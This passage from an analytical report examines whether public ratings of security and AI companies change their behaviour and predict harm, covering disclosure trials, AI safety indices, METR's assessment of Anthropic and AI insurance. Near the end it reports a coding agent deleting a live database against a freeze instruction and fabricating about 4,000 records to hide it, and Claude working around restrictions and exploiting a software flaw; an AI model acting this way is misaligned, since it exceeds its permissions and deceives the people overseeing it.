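| Spam, second blocklist | No change | −12% (borderline) |
| Phishing sites, first source | +1% (not significant) | +19% (borderline) |
| Phishing sites, second source | −1% (not significant) | −13% (not significant) |

Only the two results for the first blocklist are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 13% result barely meets that threshold, and it is one of four outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

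The 35% is probably too high. It comes from comparing treated firms that had sent spam before the trial with their matched control firms, whether or not those had sent any. Firms selected for bad results tend to do better later even if nobody contacts them. About 41% of treated firms had sent spam before the trial. If these firms accounted for the whole average effect, their reduction would be about 28%.

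The effect also faded. Spam fell by about 15% after the first email and 16% after the second, but the 7% fall after the third was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that firms had stopped responding.

The reported phishing results changed between versions of the study. The workshop version, *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), reported no significant effect. The conference version added a "marginally significant" reduction among firms that were neither internet providers nor web hosts. In the published article, *Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, 2020), phishing did not fall overall, but the reduction among firms that were not web hosts was statistically significant. The article also found that spam fell significantly according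 to one of the two sources, and that firms responded more in places with more developed information technology.

The phishing result for the smaller group deserves less confidence than the spam result. Only 124 firms in the analysis had a phishing site in any month, and some of those were hosting companies. The conference version adds that six of 46 treated firms with phishing sites removed them all soon after responding to the emails or website, but gives no figure for the 43 comparable control firms.

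Hosting companies might not respond because removing the phishing sites would cost them revenue. Co-author Gene Moo Lee told UBC Sauder School of Business that paying customers operated the sites, which did the hosting companies no harm. Cleaning up an infected computer, by contrast, protects the company that owns it.

### Awareness, reputation and comparison with peers

Tang and colleagues proposed three reasons why a public score might change behaviour. A company may learn of a problem it had missed (awareness), fear losing customers (reputation), or dislike doing worse than its competitors (peer comparison). How a rater should deliver its scores depends on which of these reasons matters. If awareness is enough, the rater can email the company privately instead of publishing its score.

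Tang and Whinston tried to separate the first two using the list itself. They attribute the improvement among unlisted organisations mainly to awareness, and that among listed ones mainly to reputation. This is plausible but not conclusive. An unlisted company may have cleaned up to protect its reputation by staying off next month's list. A listed company also learned its exact spam volume, so it had more information as well as more publicity.

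The American trial is a better test because the researchers reported similar information privately to some organisations and publicly for others. The private reports did not reduce spam, even though they told each organisation about its spam and how it ranked among its peers. Publicity seems to have reduced spam from the heaviest senders. The trial does not show whose opinion those senders cared about. The researchers told them that anyone could see their results, which might have worried them even if no customer ever looked.

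The Asian trial can't separate the effect of the emails from that of the public listing, because every treated firm received both. The 2018 workshop paper's title calls the experiment a test of "information disclosure", while the published title refers to "awareness", although the treatment was the same. Choi and colleagues found larger reductions among firms that opened the emails, and larger still among those that visited the website. But firms chose whether to open the emails or visit the site, and a firm that reads security warnings may be more likely to fix its computers anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that the emails may have reached technical staff rather than customers or investors, which would have limited the publicity.

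Comparing companies with their peers can discourage improvement. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013), a working paper on SpamRankings.net, reports that organisations were less likely to cut their spam when the top spammer was sending more. A company responsible for 50,000 messages may feel little pressure if the worst offender sends three million. A rater could avoid this by comparing each company with a fixed standard, though none of these experiments tested that.

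He and colleagues also found that organisations responded to their industry peers after the American trial. Scoring one company may therefore improve security at others, but this makes the effect of publicity harder to estimate. If companies in the control group improved their security because their competitors had, the gap between the groups would understate that effect.

### From less spam to better security

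All three experiments used the score itself as the outcome measure. The researchers told each company how much spam it sent and, in the Asian trial, how many phishing sites it hosted, then measured the same things again. A drop in spam benefits the people who would have received it, but it is weaker evidence that the companies became harder to attack.

Spam can also take very little effort to reduce. The security chief of a medical centre told Tang and colleagues that, after the centre came first in the rankings, staff found one user whose account had sent thousands of messages. They asked her to change her password, which "stopped the spam immediately". The next month they found another user with the same problem. The ranking helped the centre find two stolen accounts, but changing those passwords would not stop other employees from giving theirs away.

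Tang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have dealt with spam and ignored everything else. They suggest checking whether other problems, such as phishing, improve when a rater publishes only spam figures. If those problems don't improve, the rater would have to publish a separate score for each problem it wants companies to fix. The Asian trial doesn't show whether publishing spam figures alone reduces other problems, because companies received their spam and phishing results together.

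No trial measured breaches, and none was large enough to show convincingly whether publicity reduced them. Each arm of the American trial had about 2,640 organisations. At the yearly incident rate of 2.35% in Marsh McLennan's insurance data, an arm that size would have about 31 incidents in six months. If publicity prevented a fifth of them, the arms would differ by about six incidents, which could easily happen by chance.

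The link between spam and breaches is also too uncertain to infer a drop in breaches from a drop in spam. Data on botnet infections, the source of most spam, did not improve Gallagher Re's model of insurance claims, so a company could cut its spam by a third without measurably changing its risk of a claim.

Outside cybersecurity, researchers have measured whether harm falls after disclosure. Tang and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, which found that inspection scores rose and certain diseases became less common after restaurants had to disclose their hygiene grades. An equivalent study of security ratings would need breach records for companies with public scores and for a comparison group without public scores.

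## Judging whether ratings have changed AI developers

No researcher appears to have randomly assigned AI developers to be rated, as the spam researchers did with other companies. The evidence comes from developers that changed after someone graded them, and some of those changes would have happened anyway. After being graded, a developer may publish more about its safety work (disclosure), do that work differently (practice) or cause less harm, but most ratings of AI companies mainly measure disclosure.

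### Face-analysis products after a public audit

The best-designed study is Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which followed up an earlier audit. In early 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and named the companies that sold them. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. *Actionable Auditing* tested the same companies again in August 2018, using the same photographs of members of parliament, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

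| Company | Overall error, first audit | Overall error, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | No figure | 8.7% | No figure | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | No figure | 6.6% | No figure | 22.5% |

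The three named companies cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. By August 2018 all three had lower error rates than both companies the first audit had not named.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos at the start, so this is not a difference-in-differences comparison. The two might have improved just as much as the named companies, but from a worse position. That is unlikely for Amazon. IBM made the smallest proportional improvement of the named companies, and it still halved its error on darker-skinned women. If Amazon had also halved its error, it would have started at about 63%, which is worse than guessing at random. Kairos would have started at 45%, which is high but possible.

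The audit is the most likely reason for the improvement, since the three named companies took only months to fix the weakness it had exposed. But the auditors did not choose those companies at random, and the companies may already have been working on the problem. They could also have tuned their products to that particular set of photographs.

Even so, outsiders measured a change in the products themselves, which is better evidence about practice than anything in the later indices of AI companies. Raji and Buolamwini did not measure harm, such as what happened to people the products misclassified. Their result is also hard to extend to current AI systems, because each of these products answered one question with a known correct answer. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), they wrote, "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

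### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. At face value, developers became much more open and then lost most of that gain.

Part of the rise in scores was real. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and for the second they asked developers to submit reports on the same 100 indicators. Developers supplied information that had not been public before on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for most of the 21-point increase. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75. The developers gave the new information to the people scoring them, which is good evidence that the index increased disclosure.

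The later fall is much harder to interpret. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included a commitment to adjust its indicators as the field changed, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used a redesigned set and covered different companies. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six more. The 17-point drop therefore reflects the new indicators and the different companies as well as any real loss of openness. IBM probably did disclose more, since its score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. Finding out whether the others became more secretive would require scoring their 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

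None of this shows that developers changed their practices, because a developer can earn points by clearly explaining that it does very little to check its training data. The index also doesn't measure harm.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averages them. The following table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier.

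| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | – |

Half of these changes are too small to mean much. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators within each area, and the panel gained a member between the two editions. One expert grading a full letter lower than the other six would lower an average by 0.14, more than the change at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Alibaba Cloud.

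The experts may also have become stricter. In risk assessment, where the six indicators stayed the same, grades fell at six of the eight companies that appear in both editions. OpenAI took the lead in this area even though its grade dropped from B to C+. It is more likely that the experts expected more as the models became more capable, or had less evidence to go on, than that six companies all got worse at risk assessment in seven months.

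Cooperation also affects the scores. The institute sends companies a survey, and whether they answer it is one of the 37 indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part in the December edition. Five also took part in July, but xAI, for the first time since the index began, was not one of them. Meta, the only company whose score rose, answered the survey. Some of xAI's fall and Meta's rise may therefore reflect what they told the institute rather than changes in their behaviour.

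Over a longer period the grades have improved. According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted on the DeepLearning.AI forum, Anthropic got a C in the first edition in 2024, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D+. During that time several companies published or expanded their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. The index may have encouraged this, but legal requirements did too. The institute itself notes that companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States.

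While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped important pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ to B−. Evidently, a company can give up one of its strongest promises and still earn a better grade by improving other parts of its framework. The index did not prevent the retreat, though the retreat may have been larger without it.

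The institute's "Current Harms" category consists mostly of safety benchmarks and checks on companies' safeguards. In 2026 the institute added an indicator for major incidents and companies' responses to them. The category has no harm rate, such as serious incidents per million users, so readers can't tell from it whether a company with a better grade causes less harm. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and that the category probably understates real harm.

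SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only developers' published safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in its 2025 ratings than in its first ratings in October 2024. Anthropic still came first in 2025 with 35%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few firm commitments. The rating may therefore understate what Google does on safety.

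If the ratings put strong pressure on companies, the companies should at least copy each other's better policies. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They calculated that a company could score 51% by adopting every leading practice already in use at another company. That is almost three times the median score, so most companies had not done this.

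SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, so when a company improves on both ratings, the two results are not independent.

### METR and Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic changed its public position within days of an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The assessment was closer to an audit than to an external rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

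Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company can reach it if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about this in successive documents, including the filings for its planned share sale.

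| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic's first filing warns that it may not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | An amended filing says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
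| November 10 | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main benchmark, the speed-up was a factor of 1.9. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

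The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, and calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

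METR's criticism may not have been the only reason Anthropic changed its position. On November 6, Cotra (2026) added to the pressure by arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings showed the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

However, Anthropic had said three days before METR published anything that it might soon meet the threshold, so publication can't have caused that earlier change. METR could still have influenced the change privately, since its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and had finished by October 29. The order of the public documents therefore doesn't show whether METR influenced the change.

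Anthropic's own estimates were also approaching 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites earlier figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from documents the company released with its models. If the acceleration was growing, METR and Anthropic would both have noticed it in the same data at about the same time, even if neither had listened to the other. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose important risks, whatever an outside assessor thinks.

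Anthropic also gave a different basis for its decision. It said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. METR had mainly estimated how fast progress had already become. Companies don't always give their real reasons, so METR may still have influenced the decision. Dated drafts of the filing would be better evidence. If Anthropic had drafted the decision before METR shared any findings, METR probably didn't cause it. If the wording changed straight after a meeting with METR, METR probably did.

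An earlier exchange provides better evidence of influence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Alongside the original review, METR published a second version that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Such specific corrections would be hard to explain without the review.

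METR had also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning early evidence of acceleration, and the August report used such indicators. This too could be a response to the review. But according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had revised the threshold in the meantime, and it might have needed new evidence for that reason.

These are all changes in disclosure. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work once it meets the threshold, and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. On November 10 the company said only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. If it introduces those measures sooner than it otherwise would have, its practice will have changed too. METR measured the pace of research rather than harm, so its assessment can't show whether the measures would make anyone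 safer.

### Certified AI vendors

Insurance could influence AI vendors more than a published grade could, because a vendor that fails an insurer's tests may lose its cover or a large customer. This gives vendors a clear reason to add any safeguards they need to pass. AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, combines an audit with repeated technical tests and uses the result to support insurance.

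Test records from before and after certification could show whether ratings have changed developers' behaviour. Suppose an auditor gets an agent to reveal customer data in 8 out of 100 attempts, and in only 1 out of 100 after the vendor makes changes. The product has improved, which a better transparency score alone could not establish. But the vendor might have fixed the fault anyway to satisfy its customers, and the improvement might not last once the vendor switches to a new model.

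No published study appears to have compared the harm caused by certified and uncertified vendors. Careful vendors are more likely to apply for certification, so a simple comparison would have the same selection problem as one between monitored and unmonitored drivers.

Insurance claims can't fill this gap on their own, because they leave out uninsured vendors. If certified vendors are more likely to be insured, more of their losses will be recorded, and certification could seem to make them less safe.

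## Choosing what to measure in a deployed AI system

Before anyone can test whether an AI rating predicts harm, the rater has to decide whether to rate a model, a product built on the model, the company that deploys the product or the company that developed the model. A score for one of these can mislead people who read it as a score for another.

### The same model in different products

A dispute over chatbots' answers before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows the problem. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The researchers put common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven AI services. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated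 fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

Part of the test used Claude's developer interface, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic said that some of its safeguards may have been inactive there, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, missing safeguards don't explain much of the error rate. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day, and publishing both sets of results, would show how much the error rates differ.

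Meta made a stronger version of this objection during an earlier election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test of Meta's Llama 2 model through a developer interface. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, Meta AI, which mostly sent people to official sources. But the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) reports that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe also ran Llama 2, which had told Californians that they could vote by text message. The result therefore applied to a model that voters could easily reach, although Meta was right that it didn't describe Meta AI.

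| What is rated | What the score can describe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Behaviour under fixed test conditions | Safeguards, instructions and tools that others add |
| Product | Behaviour of the finished service | How a particular business sets it up |
| Deployer | How one business uses its AI systems | Faults it shares with every other user of the same model |
| Developer | How a company builds and tests its models | Differences between its products |

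For a public chatbot, the product is the best thing to rate, because most users get roughly the same service. Even then, raters should specify the version, the interface and the language. A rating based only on English would not have shown the gap in Gardner's test, where 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

A rater assessing an AI agent inside a business needs to look at how that business has set it up. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, gives the example of two organisations that use the same model, one to draft documents that an employee reviews and the other to start transactions or modify software with little supervision. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its tasks and reviewers correct 95% of those mistakes, so that 0.25% of its tasks end in an uncorrected mistake. An agent with a 1% error rate and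 no reviewer would leave four times as many mistakes uncorrected, although it would score better on a test of the model alone.

A score for the developer, such as the Future of Life Institute's grades, can't distinguish between these two agents.

### Signals that outsiders can collect

A rater could choose from at least six kinds of evidence about a deployed system:

| Signal | What is visible from outside | Main cost | Harm it might predict |
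|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test queries | Answers from any product open to the public | Checking the answers | Frequent errors, such as wrong advice |
| Changes between versions | Different answers to the same questions | Repeating tests enough to rule out chance | New faults after an update |
| Permissions and tools | Little beyond the vendor's documentation | Obtaining and checking the deployer's settings | How large a loss could become |
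| Speed of fixing faults | Whether a reported fault still works | Finding faults and reporting them safely | Repeated misuse of known faults |
| Incident history | Publicly reported failures | Matching reports to products | Further incidents of the same kind |
| Published safeguards | Whatever the company publishes | Reading it, which is cheap | Little, unless tests confirm that the safeguards work |

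Test queries are the closest equivalent of Bitsight's scans. They cost little to send, but somebody has to judge the answers. If a rater puts 200 questions to each of seven services, and a person takes two minutes to check each answer, one round takes about 47 hours. An AI grader would be faster, but the rater would then have to check the grader. Even with 200 questions, a measured error rate of 33% would have a margin of about 6.5 percentage points either way.

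The choice of questions and marking rules also affects the result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. The studies counted different faults, so Gardner's much lower figure of 13.9% doesn't show that chatbots improved between May and October. A rater who wants to follow a product over time has to keep the marking rules fixed and reuse the same questions, preferably secret ones so that companies can't prepare for them.

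Repeating the same questions can also reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. Gardner found that in October the AI services sharply reduced how often they cited social media, especially Instagram. Campaign websites went from receiving slightly fewer citations than social media to receiving about two and a half times as many. An outsider can detect such a change without knowing whether it came from a new model, search tool or instruction. But detecting a change doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate, so a rater shouldn't treat every change as a rise in risk.

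An AI system's permissions are a better guide to how bad a failure could be than to how often failures will happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 blueprint for AI insurance, describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. The same mistake would have done far less damage if the agent's access to the database had been read-only. Outsiders can seldom see a system's permissions, so the most useful information about severity is also the hardest to get without the deployer's help.

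The rating should include how quickly developers repair faults, because patching speed predicted incidents better than Bitsight's overall rating in Marsh McLennan's insurance data on cybersecurity. An AI rater could report a fault privately and retest it every day. But AI faults seldom disappear as completely as a patched software flaw. A trick that worked in 30 out of 100 attempts may still work in two after a repair, so the rater has to decide in advance what counts as fixed. It should also try reworded versions, in case the company blocked only the exact phrase in the report. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, a claim that anyone with the original questions could check.

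Incident history is easy to collect, but it makes less-used products look safer. A chatbot with 100 million users will have more reported failures than one with 10,000, even if it is safer per conversation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes an index of incidents relative to usage for frontier AI, but a rater comparing products would need usage figures for each one. As with Bitsight's deductions for breaches, a test of the score should count only incidents after the rating date.

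Published safeguards are the weakest of the six signals. When Proof News asked Meta how it advised developers building on Llama 2 about election questions, the company pointed to its Responsible Use Guide. The guide's existence is little evidence of whether a chatbot built on Llama 2 would invent a way to vote. Such documents are more useful when a rater tests the claims in them. If a company says its chatbot refers voters to official sources, the rater can ask the chatbot voting questions and count the referrals.

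Test queries and permissions are the most sensible combination for a first AI rating, since test queries indicate how often a system fails and permissions indicate how much damage a failure could do. A rating based only on what can be observed from outside would have to leave out most of the information on permissions, so it should claim to predict only how often errors occur.

### Usage data and the problem of cooperation

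Sending test queries to an AI system is like giving a driver a driving test. Usage data records what people ask the system to do and how it responds, much as telematics records a driver's ordinary trips. Model providers hold much of this data because requests pass through their servers.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports such data from an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting, 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. A rater could use such figures to estimate how many people a known fault affects, which it could not do from test queries, however many it ran.

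The last figure is very uncertain because 0.002% of the whole sample is only five conversations. Anthropic also chose the categories, did the counting and decided what to publish. Similarly, Anthropic selected the cases in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes some of the cases of misuse it detected between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of misuse from them or compare it with another provider's.

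*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects AI insurance to develop in two stages. Insurers would first run frequent, labour-intensive tests to learn which safeguards work. Later, cloud companies and model providers would supply usage data, which would make monitoring cheaper. The paper also recommends using the data to set premiums, because insurers don't yet have enough claims to rely on.

Getting that cooperation may be difficult. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer would have few alternatives if one refused. A provider that agreed would also be giving insurers evidence of faults in its own product. If only providers with good records agreed, monitored systems would look safer because of who volunteered, as can happen with drivers who volunteer to be monitored.

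Usage data are also an incomplete record of harm. The provider can see that an agent approved a refund, but often not whether the customer was entitled to it. Only the deployer, or sometimes only the customer, knows what happened next.

### What current schemes measure

Cowbell's rating is continuous but not outside-in, because its data come from software connectors inside the client's systems. Cowbell has added three AI factors to the eight on which it already scored businesses. "AI Exposure" covers whether a business knows which AI systems it runs, what data they can reach, how important their decisions are and whether people can reverse those decisions. "AI Vulnerability" covers reliability, including false answers, bias, data leaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a system. "AI Assurance" covers documentation, access controls, testing and other governance.

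These are sensible things for an underwriter to know, but the exposure factor combines what agents are allowed to do with whether the business keeps track of them. One business might keep track of every agent but let them all move money, while another has lost track of a few harmless writing tools. Both could get a middling score, although the first needs tighter permissions and the second needs an inventory. The assurance factor could also reward good paperwork. Cowbell's announcement gives no evidence that any of the three factors predicts claims, although an insurer is unusually well placed to check.

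AIUC-1, which combines an audit with repeated technical tests, covers the vendor's agent rather than everything a business does with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for the company behind AIUC-1, describes standards partly as minimum requirements for getting insured. A certificate suits that purpose but is less informative as a rating, because two vendors can hold the same certificate even if one barely passed. Researchers would learn more by comparing the underlying test results with later losses.

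Armilla and Munich Re sell AI insurance, so what they cover indicates what they need to measure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of 26 insurance products and exclusions on 55 AI threats. Armilla emphasises false answers and wider AI liability in its materials. Munich Re emphasises the decline in a model's performance as real-world data diverge from its training data, a risk the company has insured since 2018. A test for Armilla should therefore predict how often false answers lead to claims, whereas Munich Re needs repeated measurements of performance, and an AI product may do well on one and badly on the other.

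None of these schemes explains in public how a new observation should change the estimated risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a mathematical answer. They define risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the harm it would cause. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $500,000, the risk is $100 + $500, or $600.

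CENTRY can't observe R directly, so it estimates how much of the risk comes from the system's data, hardware and models. In each cycle, it predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far the actual interaction differs. It then infers which component could explain the difference and updates its own model and estimates before the next prediction. CENTRY separates short-term variation from slower changes in the components, so it can distinguish an odd conversation from a lasting fault.

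A simplified example shows how such an update works. Suppose a rater gives a new refund agent a 10% chance of having a faulty model. A sound model would grant refunds in 10% of conversations and a faulty one in 20%. If six of the next 20 conversations end in a refund, that result is about 12 times as likely with a faulty model as with a sound one, so the rater raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 58%.

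But the shop may have recalled a defective kettle, in which case the refunds are correct. Surprising behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, and a system that leaks data in the same way every day may soon stop being surprising. Records that link behaviour to its causes would help if somebody collected them, and CENTRY can use them. Its basic form also leaves out tools, human oversight and the setting in which people use the system. Banerjee and Raju say these could be added, and call their three components a first approximation. They prove what CENTRY can do under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, but neither the proofs nor the example shows that its risk estimates match actual harm.

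### Choosing a harm record

Any of these scores needs a harm record to be tested against, and every available record leaves out a lot:

| Harm record | What gets into it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Failures that somebody notices and makes public | Private failures and small ones that attract no attention |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders report | Uninsured companies, excluded losses and small losses that they pay themselves |
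| Lawsuits | Disputes that are worth the legal costs | Small harms, private settlements and victims who don't know that AI was involved |
| Mandatory reports | Severe incidents that meet a legal definition | Everything below the threshold and anything the company didn't notice |

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for showing what can go wrong, but a famous company's mistake is more likely to make the news than the same mistake by an unknown one. A score that merely identified famous companies could therefore seem to predict harm, just as the names of organisations predicted publicly reported breaches.

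Insurance claims avoid some of this bias, but insurers don't necessarily label a claim as AI-related. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was under policies that didn't explicitly cover AI. Insurers may therefore record an agent's mistake as a cyber incident or professional negligence. To build a harm record, someone would have to reread those claims and check whether an AI system was involved.

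Changes in insurance contracts can also distort the count. If AI systems cause 40 insured losses a year and the insurers covering half of them then exclude AI, the record will show 20 claims the next year even if nothing has become safer. Leung and colleagues found insurers adding AI cover and AI exclusions at the same time. Their results describe insurers' public positions rather than paid claims, so researchers can't use them to correct the count, but the results do show that researchers will have to track changes in cover.

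Lawsuits provide more detail than most databases, though often years later. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and a Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline in 2024. A company could change its model several times in those two years. A new lawsuit is only an allegation, and the number of lawsuits depends on the law as well as on how much harm occurs.

The duty to report AI incidents is recent and covers mostly severe cases. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can enforce that duty from August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

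The Act also imposes a reporting duty on companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in many cases until December 2027. Even under the original timetable, researchers would have only four months of reports by December 2026.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must also alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so researchers can't match an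 incident to a rated product.

If a chatbot gave someone the wrong voting deadline, it's unlikely that either law would require a report. The reports may help governments respond to serious incidents, but they will do little to help test a rating of everyday reliability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers pool their incident data, and that the US government require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. The pooled data would be more useful for testing ratings if researchers could link each incident to the product and version involved, under a confidentiality agreement.

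For a first test, the best measure of harm is probably the money that deployers lose through customer-facing agents, such as wrongly issued refunds. Businesses already keep transaction records, these losses happen often enough to count, and an independent reviewer can check a sample of transactions without relying on customers to complain. This measure would cover only one kind of harm, and deployers would have to share their records. But unlike any of the public sources, it would provide a clear outcome defined the same way for every product.

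### Incidents that come to light late

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how unreliable a recent harm record can be. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

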